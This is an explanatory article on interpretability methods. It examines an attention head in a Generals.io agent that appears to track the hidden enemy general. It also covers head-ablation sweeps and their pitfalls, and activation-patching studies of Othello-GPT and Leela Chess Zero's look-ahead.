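The agent's 24 × 24 input grid divides into 64 patches of 3 × 3 cells. Besides the patch tokens and two tokens for the opponent's history, the network has a value token, which it uses to estimate who will win. Straka and colleagues used the value token as the querying token, so that each of the 56 heads gives a map of the board. Straka laid out the maps of all heads in a grid and stepped through games one move at a time (*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, 2026). Head 4 of layer 5 (counting from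 zero) stood out at once. Three or four others looked interpretable, but it was harder to say what they meant.

In one example game, the head's attention begins as a broad band around the player's own starting position. By turn 44, after the first meeting with the enemy, it covers about a third of the map, with three likely regions. By turn 55 it has narrowed towards one of them, although the player has seen nothing more of the opponent. Straka and colleagues suggest that the lack of an attack may count as evidence, because an opponent who had started nearby could already have arrived. By turn 233 the player has seen the general, and the attention concentrates on the patch containing it.

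They then compared the head's peak with the general's true location on every turn of 2,048 self-play games, 1.5 million turns in all:

| Phase | Peak on the general's patch | Peak within one patch | Mean distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |

A random guess among the 64 patches would be right 1.6% of the time and within one patch 12% of the time. In the middle phase, accuracy improves with the time since contact. Straka and colleagues ranked all 56 heads by their average weight on the general's patch, and this head came first.

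They interpret the head as representing plausible locations of the general, but state that the results do not establish a causal role in the policy. They also describe the head as an exception, since most heads lack a clear interpretation and the information seems to be spread over much of the network. Straka's article makes the stronger claim that the head "reasons about it very well", often finding the hidden base within a few moves. But even after contact, the attention peak misses the right patch on about two thirds of the turns when the general is still hidden.

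### Simpler explanations for the same figures

A uniform guess is too easy to beat because the rules place the two generals at least 17 steps apart. On an open 20 × 20 map with the player's own general in a corner, 153 of the 400 cells are too close, which leaves 247 for the opponent's general. If each of these is equally likely, a guessed patch of nine permitted cells contains the general 3.6% of the time (9/247). A well-chosen patch would also be within one patch of the general about 33% of the time. On the largest maps, 23 cells on a side, the two figures fall to about 2.4% and 22%. A player who starts nearer the middle can rule out more of the board and do better. The head's 3% and 23% before contact are therefore roughly what the distance rule alone would give.

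The peak may understate how much information the head contains in this phase. When weights are nearly equal across a broad band, the location of the highest one is close to arbitrary, as in the four-square example. The total weight the head places on permitted patches would be a fairer measure.

The 32% after contact is too high for the distance rule to explain as easily, but another simple rule might come close. For example, it could base its guess on where enemy units have appeared and exclude everything the player has already explored. Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program for the game, infers the general's location from scoreboard changes and from where enemy armies reappear, so its guesses would make a good comparison.

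A trained predictor would be a more demanding comparison. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a Stratego agent with a separate network trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. A similar network for Generals.io would show how much the visible evidence reveals about the general's location. If it found the right patch on 35% of turns, the head's 32% would be close to the most that evidence allows, but if it found the patch on 80%, the head would be a crude guide at best.

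The 94% figure for revealed generals is the weakest evidence of inference. One of the agent's 38 input planes marks every general the player has seen and keeps the mark after the cell disappears from view, so in this phase the head only has to attend to a mark in the input. The plane also marks the player's own general, but the head can tell the two apart using other planes that show who owns each cell. Another plane marks fogged cells known to contain a structure, which may be a mountain, a castle or a general. If that includes generals the player hasn't seen yet, the input also narrows the search earlier in the game.

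The phases also differ in much more than what the player knows about the general. In later turns, more territory has been explored, armies are bigger, and more enemy land is in view. The third phase contains only games in which the player found the general before the end. Every turn counts equally, so long games have more influence than short ones. Matching turns by turn number and size of the explored area would remove some of these differences.

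*Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, notes that it is hard to recreate slight variations of the same situation in a changing environment. Matched conditions should be easier to build in Generals.io, because only the starting map is random and Straka and colleagues have released a simulator that reproduces the game's rules exactly.

The softmax also complicates the comparison, because a patch can gain weight without any change in its own score. Suppose all 64 patches start with equal scores, and so a weight of 1.6% each. If exploration drives the scores of 48 patches far down, the weights of the other 16 rise to about 6.3% each. A head that only gives explored patches lower scores would therefore seem to be locating the general. To tell the difference, a researcher can look at the scores before the softmax, or at the ratio of the general's patch's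 weight to that of another unexplored patch, which doesn't depend on the remaining tokens.

### Choosing a head after seeing its maps

Straka picked the head because its maps looked meaningful, and choosing a head this way can mistake noise for a finding. If each of 56 heads had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is $1 - 0.95^{56}$, or 94%. The real number of comparisons is larger than 56, because someone looking through the maps would just as readily notice a head that followed castles or armies instead of the general.

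*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon and found apparent activity related to human emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper shows the same effect in BERT with random weights, where some correlations with the sentiment of film reviews pass the usual threshold for significance. It recommends running the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. For Generals.io, this would mean comparing head 4's score with the best score among the 56 heads in an untrained copy of the agent.

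A simpler precaution is to choose the head using one half of the games and measure it on the other. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses this kind of split to study rankings of language models, where the winner's score tends to be too high because luck helped it win.

Luck explains very little here. Even if each of the 2,048 games counted as only one observation, the standard error of the 32% would be about one percentage point, which is too small for choosing among 56 heads to turn 1.6% into 32%. Selection would matter much more in a study of fifty games, or for a difference of two or three points. With this much data, the greater risk is that the researcher also chooses the description after seeing the maps. "Follows the general", "follows the middle of enemy territory" and "follows unexplored land beyond the point of contact" may all fit the same maps.

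A description of what a head does may also hold only in some conditions. Straka and colleagues noticed that many heads seem to change function at events such as the first contact or the first capture of a castle. In his article, Straka mentions a head that tracked castles early in the game and attended to something else once the enemy general came into view. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, where one head was already known to help measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also links the two parts of a year such as 1776 and links the pieces of long words.

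However, a head's attention map can change without its function changing. Luger and colleagues studied another head, known for picking out the answer to multiple-choice questions, and found that it more generally copies whichever earlier content is about to become relevant, although they are not fully convinced that this covers all its behaviour. The castle head might likewise follow one rule throughout, such as attending to the most valuable target in reach, as the maps are consistent with both this and a change of function.

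### How to test the reading

Ablating head 4 of layer 5 could show whether the agent uses the head's guess about the general. Where to look for an effect depends on the output modules, which compute the win estimate from the value token alone and the policy from the board tokens alone. The agent's layers are numbered 0 to 6, so what the head writes to the value token feeds the win estimate but can affect the moves only through attention in layer 6. The attention maps are therefore more direct evidence about the agent's estimate of its chances than about its choice of moves.

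Head 4 also computes a separate map for each board token, and silencing the whole head would remove those too. A more precise test would replace only the value token's map with the head's average map for the same phase. If the agent relies on the guess, its win estimate should change most in positions where the general's location matters most, such as when a large army stands close to the suspected patch. A similar change to another head should have less effect.

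*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an ablation test of one head in a network that solves Sudoku. The head's attention maps suggested that it collects the digits already placed in the middle three columns, so that the network can rule them out there. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the logits of the digits it should have suppressed rose by 1.43, while those of control digits fell by 0.17.

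Changing the input would test a different part of the interpretation, namely what the head responds to. Moving the hidden general can't test this, because every map stays exactly the same as long as the general is out of sight and the rest of the input is unchanged. The researcher has to change the evidence instead, for example by erasing the record of where enemy units have appeared or altering the history of the opponent's army and land. If the head combines such clues, its attention should spread out again or move to a different region.

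An experiment by Luger and colleagues shows that these changes also need controls. In a passage about Zambia, a head attended from the name "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word with a weight of 0.87. They suspected that the head links a place to content about a different place. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as expected. But the median weight for the other African countries was only 0.27, so most of the drop would have occurred with a typical replacement. Only the further fall from 0.27 to 0.08 supports their explanation.

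The plane that marks revealed generals allows a similar test. A researcher could add a false mark while the general is still hidden, once on a patch where the evidence suggests the general is likely to be and once on a patch the player has already found empty. The second board could never arise in play, so the network's response to it might be unreliable. But if the attention peak moved to the mark just as readily in both cases, the high accuracy after the general is discovered would reflect attention to the mark, and only the middle phase would still be evidence that the head infers the general's location.

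## Silencing attention heads one at a time

An attention map can show that a head follows the hidden general, but not whether the agent's play depends on that head. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, compared two heads in the same layer with equally narrow attention. Only one of them had a large effect when silenced. To find the heads that matter, a researcher can run a head sweep, which silences each head in turn and records how the output changes.

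### The sweep step by step

1. Choose a set of positions that show the behaviour, and a number $m$ that measures it, such as the logit of a forking move.
2. Run the intact network on each position $s$ and record $m(s)$.
3. Replace the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ on all squares, let the rest of the computation run, and record the new value $m_{l,h}(s)$.
4. Compute the effect $\Delta_{l,h}(s) = m(s) - m_{l,h}(s)$. A positive effect means that the head supports the behaviour.
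5. Do the same for every other head, average the effects over the positions, and arrange the averages in a grid of layers by heads.
6. Measure the heads with the largest effects again on new positions, alongside comparable heads.

As Kadem and Zheng note, a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads needs $L \times H$ of these tests, one per head. That makes 128 for Maia-3 and 360 for Leela. For Maia-3, Litman measured the change in a move's logit. The tests take little computing time. Huang ran a full set of experiments on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in about 200 seconds on an ordinary CPU.

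The measured effect includes everything that later layers do differently once the head is silent. Heads in those layers compute new queries and keys, so they may read from other squares as well as copy different content. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a variant that records all attention weights in an intact run and reuses them in the ablated run, so that later heads read from the same places as before and only the content they copy can change. In that study, ablation gave similar results with and without the reused weights. In a chess network, a large difference between the two would suggest that the silenced head helps determine where later heads read from.

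### Where to make the cut

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The output projection $W_O$ mixes the outputs of a layer's heads, so the researcher must change a head's output before it reaches the projection.

Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 2 and 1, and that the projection turns these into their sum and their difference. The layer then adds (3, 1) to the residual stream. Without the first head it would add (1, −1). If someone instead sets the first number of the projection's output to zero, the layer adds (0, 1). This removes both heads' contributions to the first number and leaves the first head's contribution to the second.

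Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured how much it matters. On a word-copying task, the effects of GPT-2's 144 heads under the wrong method correlated at only 0.057 with those under the correct one, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap.

Chess transformers join and mix their heads in the same way, so a sweep of Leela or Maia-3 could go wrong for the same reason. To guard against this, Huang's code checks before each experiment that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

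### What to put in the head's place

Write $z_i(s)$ for the head's output on square $i$ in position $s$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement for $z_i(s)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mu_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n z_i(s_n)$, the average over $N$ reference positions | What does the head contribute beyond its usual output? |
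| Resample | $z_i(s')$, where $s'$ is another position drawn at random | What happens if the head's output belongs to an unrelated position? |

A head's output is its average plus a deviation, $z_i(s) = \mu_i + \delta_i(s)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters for the many chess heads whose attention maps are nearly the same in every position. Suppose the output of such a head is also nearly constant, and adds 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 to a move's logit in three positions. Zero ablation gives effects of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so the head looks essential. Mean ablation replaces each contribution with the average, 2.0, and gives effects of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the head looks irrelevant. The network relies on the constant 2.0, but the head supplies almost no information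 about the position. A head with a fixed map can also have a varying output, because it copies whatever stands on the squares it reads from. Mean ablation then keeps the average of what the head copies and removes the differences between positions.

The three mean-ablation effects in this example add up to zero, as deviations from an average always do. Real networks are not linear, so the effects cancel only partly, but averaging signed effects can still make a head look less important than it is. It helps to calculate the mean on different positions from those used for testing.

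The choice of reference positions affects what the ablation removes. Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the reference set and keep what is constant, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). If every reference position contains a knight fork, any constant signal for "a fork is available" survives the ablation. If the positions come from ordinary games, the ablation removes most of that signal.

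Zero may seem the neutral choice, but networks have no particular reason to treat it as neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how far a replacement lies from normal activity. For a component with activation $a$ on one input and $a'$ on a matched input of the opposite kind, they assign a replacement value $v$ the dose

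$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 swaps in its value on the other input. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 when a fork is available and 3 in a matched position without one. Setting it to zero in the first position is a dose of −4, far beyond the dose of −1 that reproduces its value without the fork.

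Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information the network was using, while spoofing inserts misleading information that makes later layers treat the input as a different one or as unlike any in the training data. To reduce spoofing, they introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that does the least damage. All constants delete the same information because none depends on the input, so if zero or mean ablation does more damage than optimal ablation does, the difference must come from spoofing.

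Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 using a common task in this literature, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component (an attention head or an MLP), optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore did not come from losing information. The methods also ranked the components differently. As a benchmark, Li and Janson measured the effect of replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. Zero ablation's ranking correlated with this benchmark at 0.590, mean ablation's at 0.825 and resampling's at 0.828.

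The benchmark is a form of activation patching, and a chess version would use the same position with one piece moved. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer matched replacements to ablation in most situations because they change one property and hold the others constant. For a first sweep, though, ablation has the advantage of not requiring a matching position for every position tested.

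### Choosing a measure

A sweep can also produce different rankings from the same ablations, depending on how it measures the change. Many sweeps record the logit of one move, which does not show whether the other logits moved with it. If a head's removal adds the same constant $c$ to every logit $\ell_j$, then

$$\frac{e^{\ell_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{\ell_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

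so every move keeps its probability. Take a position with three legal moves, a fork with logit 3 and two others with logits 2 and 0. Silencing head A lowers all three logits by 1.5, and silencing head B lowers only the fork's logit by 1.5:

| Measure | Intact | Head A silent | Head B silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the fork | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit difference from the best alternative | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
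| Probability of the fork | 70.5% | 70.5% | 34.8% |
| Log-odds of the fork | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.63 |
| Top move | fork | fork | the alternative |

The raw logit gives both heads the same score, although silencing head A changes nothing about the network's play.

The logit difference ignores shifts shared by both logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. It can also mislead when the intact network ranks another move above the fork, because almost any damage that pushes the moves towards equal probability will raise the fork's relative score. Removing a head can then seem to favour the fork when it has only made the network worse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

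Log-odds, which Jenner and colleagues used for Leela, compare the move with all its alternatives together:

$$\ln \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = \ell_i - \ln \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\ell_j}.$$

A move's log-odds stay the same when all the logits shift by the same amount, and they change one for one with the move's own logit if the other logits stay the same. The change in probability also depends on the starting probability. A drop of 1.5 in log-odds takes a move from 50% to 18%, but from 99% only to about 96%, and from 1% to 0.2%. Ranking heads by the change in probability therefore gives more weight to positions in which the network was undecided.

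Measuring the probability of the right answer can also miss heads that work against it, since a probability near zero cannot fall much further. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 on altered sentences, restored the original activations of one head at a time, and looked for unusually large effects. With matched sentences, they found both known suppressing heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

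Counting how often the top move changes is closer to what a player would notice, but the count depends on how far ahead that move was. In the example above, lowering the fork's logit by 0.9 would not change the choice, but lowering it by 1.1 would.

Playing strength is the most practical measure but the least suitable for a sweep. A loss of 10 Elo points lowers the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 48.6%. Without draws, it takes about 4,800 games for this difference to reach twice its standard error, so testing all 128 heads in Maia-3 would take more than 600,000 games. Strength also combines every aspect of play, so a loss would not show which behaviour depended on the head. If a network imitates human moves, including mistakes, silencing a head could even make it a stronger player by making it a worse imitator.

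### Held-out data and matched controls

Some head will always rank first, even with the right ablation and a sensible measure. Huang's main experiment tests whether the top heads are special. Huang gave GPT-2 small four common words followed by the first three again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 such sequences to select the five heads with the largest effects under zero ablation, and another 100 to measure those heads again.

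GPT-2 completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly, but got 0.0% right on an unrelated task, adding two numbers. Accuracy is a poor measure in both cases because it cannot fall below zero and, near 100%, does not reflect a loss of confidence too small to change the answer. Huang therefore used the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, measured in nats. This averaged −0.83 for copying, a typical probability of about 44%, and −7.44 for addition.

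On the held-out sequences, silencing one of the five selected heads increased the loss by an average of 0.412 nats. This lowers a typical probability for the correct word from 44% to 29%, but accuracy would stay the same as long as no other word's probability rose above 29%.

Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where a head can influence all later layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer. Their average effect was higher, at 0.051, but still far below the selected heads' 0.412. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. The ranking was also stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data.

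The selected heads failed the specificity test. Silencing them raised the loss by 0.139 nats more on copying than on the sums, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets, but about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In the larger repeat, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats. In the first run, silencing the selected heads must have raised the loss on the sums by about 0.273 nats (0.412 − 0.139), so roughly two thirds of the effect on copying also appeared on an unrelated task. DistilGPT2 passed the same test, with a difference of 0.492 nats against 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001).

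Both are language models from one family, so we should not expect the same effect sizes or head positions in chess networks. Huang also used only zero ablation and a single split of the data. But the reasons for the checks apply to game networks too: the output projection mixes the heads' outputs, accuracy saturates, the top-ranked heads rank highly partly by luck, and early layers affect everything after them. Consecutive positions from one game are almost identical, so game data should also be split in half by whole games rather than single positions.

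### Redundant, joint and suppressing heads

A sweep, which silences one head at a time, can give misleading results when heads depend on one another. Suppose heads A and B both detect forks. In a redundant pair, either head is enough to raise the fork's logit from 0 to 2. In a joint pair, the logit rises only if both heads work.

| Working heads | Logit, redundant pair | Logit, joint pair |
|---|---|---|
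| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 2 | 0 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Silencing either head in the redundant pair has no effect, so a sweep suggests that neither matters, although silencing both causes a drop of 2. In the joint pair, silencing either head is enough to cause the full drop of 2, so the effects measured in a sweep add up to 4, twice the drop from silencing both.

Silencing both heads together exposes the problem. The interaction

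$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 for the redundant pair and 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 for the joint pair. If the heads contributed independently, it would be 0. Testing every pair takes many runs, however: 8,128 for Maia-3 and 64,620 for Leela.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching in the opposite direction can also help. This means inserting one head's output from a position with a fork into the network's run on a position without one. If the heads are a redundant pair, which ablation misses, either head's output alone raises the logit to 2, so patching reveals both. If they are a joint pair, which ablation finds, neither output has any effect alone, so patching misses them.

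Absolute values hide whether a head promotes or suppresses a move. If head C adds 1.5 to the fork's logit and head D subtracts 1.5, their effects in a sweep are 1.5 and −1.5, but a grid of absolute values shows 1.5 for both. A reader would count D among the heads that produce forks, even though silencing it makes forks more likely. A signed average can also mislead, because a head with an effect of 1.5 in half the positions and −1.5 in the other half averages zero, just like a head that does nothing. Reporting both the signed average and the average absolute value avoids both errors.

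### When later layers compensate

Some redundancy appears only after an ablation, when later parts of the network partly make up for the missing head. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 directly, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the later layers have made up 0.3.

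*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same phenomenon for whole attention layers of a language model. After the researchers knocked out one layer, another attention layer increased its effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the probability of the leading word, also lowered it less. The two changes were strongest at middle layers, where together they offset about 70% of the loss in the word's logit.

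GPT-2 has heads that lower the logits of words that earlier layers favour. When those layers favour a word less, these heads lower its logit less too, which helps to explain how a network with fixed weights can seem to repair itself. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name-completion task to two such heads, L10H7 and L11H10.

When heads are silenced, other heads take over more of their work. Three heads of GPT-2 normally copy the correct name to the output, and earlier research identified eight backup heads for this task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main heads changes the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

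Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backups without testing every pair. They silence each head in turn, first in the intact network and then with the main heads already silenced, and rank the other heads by how much their effects grow. In GPT-2, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for a ranking by ordinary single ablations and 50% for chance. The method depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell from 94.1% to about 40%.

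Researchers disagree about whether such components switch on or were active all along. Gong and colleagues describe the backups they found as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation comes mostly from counterweights, components that oppose a signal all the time. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and a later component always subtracts half of whatever the head wrote, so that together they add 1. Removing the head eliminates both contributions, and the logit falls by 1 rather than 2. The later component seems to have repaired half the damage, although it follows the same rule as before.

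To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. They changed these neurons in graded doses and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contribution of a component that switches on should stay flat up to some threshold, while that of a counterweight should change in proportion to the dose. For 68 components, the relationship was a straight line with a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the name-completion task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test also showed a straight-line relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

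This is good evidence that much apparent repair needs no switch. But the researchers selected the 81 components for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the sample is not representative. Under either explanation, a small effect in a sweep does not prove that a head contributes little.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. The exception is Leela, where Sandmann and colleagues found that an attention link in one head partly backs up the corresponding link in another. A second sweep of Maia-3 with one important head already silenced would take only 127 more tests and could show whether the network has backups of the kind Gong and colleagues found.

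### An Othello experiment with control patterns

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) gave each attention head in a GPT trained on Othello a "structural confidence" score for each sequence of moves, then removed heads cumulatively in order of their scores. The network kept producing legal moves more reliably when low-scoring heads were removed first than when high-scoring heads were. The score is therefore related to a head's importance, but removing heads at random from the same layers would have been a harder test than reversing the order.

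Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) made a more specific comparison in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They silenced MLP neurons rather than attention heads, but their choice of control positions would work equally well for heads.

In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own. Singh and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board. Each tree amounts to a set of rules, such as "active when this square is empty, the next one has an opponent's disc and the one after has the player's own", which describes the shortest pattern that makes a move legal. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

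For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make the same move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, at equal distances from the centre. They randomly picked one as the tested pattern, used the other as the control, and set all neurons whose rules matched the tested pattern to zero. Then they compared positions that contained only the tested pattern with positions that contained only the control pattern. The move's probability should fall mainly in the first group if the neurons detect the tested pattern, but in both groups if they support the move in general or if silencing them simply damages the network.

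| Effect on the legal move | Tested pattern, 60 squares | Control pattern, 60 squares | Tested pattern, 48 outer squares | Control pattern, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
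| Fall in legal-move accuracy | 0.0059 | 0.0030 | 0.0016 | 0.00065 |

The ablation does more damage to the tested pattern than to the controls by every measure. A logit shift shared by all moves cannot explain this, because the probabilities fall too. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. Singh and colleagues put it at roughly five- to tenfold, which fits the threshold measures on the 48 outer squares. On those squares, logits fall only 2.7 times as much as in the control positions, and probabilities twice as much. The researchers excluded the 12 central squares after finding weaker results there, so the figures for all 60 squares are the safer summary.

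Accuracy changes very little because of another ceiling effect. Othello-GPT spreads its probability about evenly over the legal moves, and this measure counts a prediction as wrong only if an illegal move ranks among the top $K$, where $K$ is the number of legal moves. In one example, the ablation lowered a legal move's logit from 8.56 to 4.05, but the illegal moves had logits of about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as correct.

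These results support the claim of a specific causal contribution, which the evidence on Huang's GPT-2 heads could not. But on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves, which their rules do not capture.

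## Head silencing in Leela Chess Zero: the look-ahead studies

Leela's network often finds sacrifices whose benefit appears only two moves later, even without a search. Jenner and colleagues tested whether it represents those later moves while choosing the first one, which they call look-ahead, or only recognises positions where such sacrifices tend to work. They intervened on single squares, whole heads and single attention weights.

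In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and a white rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They call the square where a piece lands the move's target square, so the first and second moves share the target g6, and the third has the target h4.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

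Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line. Many of these need no look-ahead, because a simple rule of thumb already suggests the right move. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker network from the Leela project, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if:

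- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a follow-up by Diogo Cruz, uses the same puzzles but gives the two thresholds for the weak network as 5% and 70%. Anyone repeating the work should therefore check the released code.

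The filter also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In most of these, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results therefore mainly describe how Leela finds sacrifices that a weak network misses.

Jenner and colleagues first tried replacing the past boards in Leela's input with zeros, copies of the current board, or an artificial history. The choice usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with and without a history, and then left the history out. The retrained network was as strong as the original, and the heads they had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

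### Altered positions for patching

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues generated an altered version of each puzzle position automatically:

1. Make every position that results from adding one pawn, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. Discard illegal positions, which typically leaves a few hundred.
2. Keep those in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
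3. Discard those in which Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. In such positions the move often fails for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn that attacks the target square.
4. Discard those that greatly improve the player's position, because some other move has probably become very strong, such as the capture of an undefended queen.
5. Of the rest, choose the position that changes Little Demon 2's policy the least.

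For the last step they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the weak network's policies in the two positions and $M$ is their average, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k},$$

which is 0 if the policies are identical and grows as they move apart.

The chosen change ruins the best move, which alters Leela's output but mostly leaves Little Demon 2's unchanged. In the example, it affects h6, a square between the rook's target and the black king. Patching then points to the parts of Leela that explain its advantage over the weak network. This procedure is well suited to finding look-ahead where it exists, but it can't show how much of Leela's ordinary play relies on look-ahead.

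### Information on the square of a later move

Jenner and colleagues replaced the residual-stream vector of one square in one layer with the vector from the altered position, then measured how far the log odds of the best first move fell. Two of their results follow from the architecture. The altered square matters most in early layers, because the inputs differ only at that square, and the target square of the first move matters most in late layers, because the policy head reads it to score the move.

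In the middle layers, however, the third move's target becomes important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took each puzzle's largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two targets. These maxima averaged only 0.55, enough to go from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because chance inflates the largest of 61 effects.

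The second move's target square showed no similar importance, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. One possible reason is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. Another is that losing information about the reply wouldn't make the first move look worse. If Leela didn't account for the pawn capture on g6, the knight move would still seem good.

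### Cutting one attention weight

Up to about layer 11, the important information in the example is stored on h4, but the policy head scores the knight move using the knight's start square and g6. Only attention can carry information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn, L12H12 stood out. Patching it lowered the value head's estimated log odds of winning by 0.49 on average, and they describe its effect on the policy as equally large.

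L12H12's attention weight from the first move's target square to the third move's target square was often large. In 29.8% of the puzzles, it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights (64 querying squares times 64 squares to read from). This suggested the head carries information "backward in time", from a later move to the current one.

Silencing the whole head can't test this idea, because it removes everything the head copies between all pairs of squares. The head's output on g6 is a sum over the squares it reads from:

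$$z_{g6} = a_{g6,h4}\,v_{h4} + \sum_{j \neq h4} a_{g6,j}\,v_j.$$

Setting $a_{g6,h4}$ to zero removes only the first term. The head still copies information to g6 from the other squares, and its output on squares other than g6 stays the same. A large effect therefore identifies the head, the square it reads from and the square it writes to.

Jenner and colleagues compared this ablation with its opposite, in which they kept the one weight and set the head's other 4,095 to zero. Removing the single weight lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 had a much smaller effect. The single-weight ablation changes only one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the drop.

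In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur but that some puzzles show none. He thought he could explain many of these exceptions individually, but acknowledged that his explanations might not convince readers.

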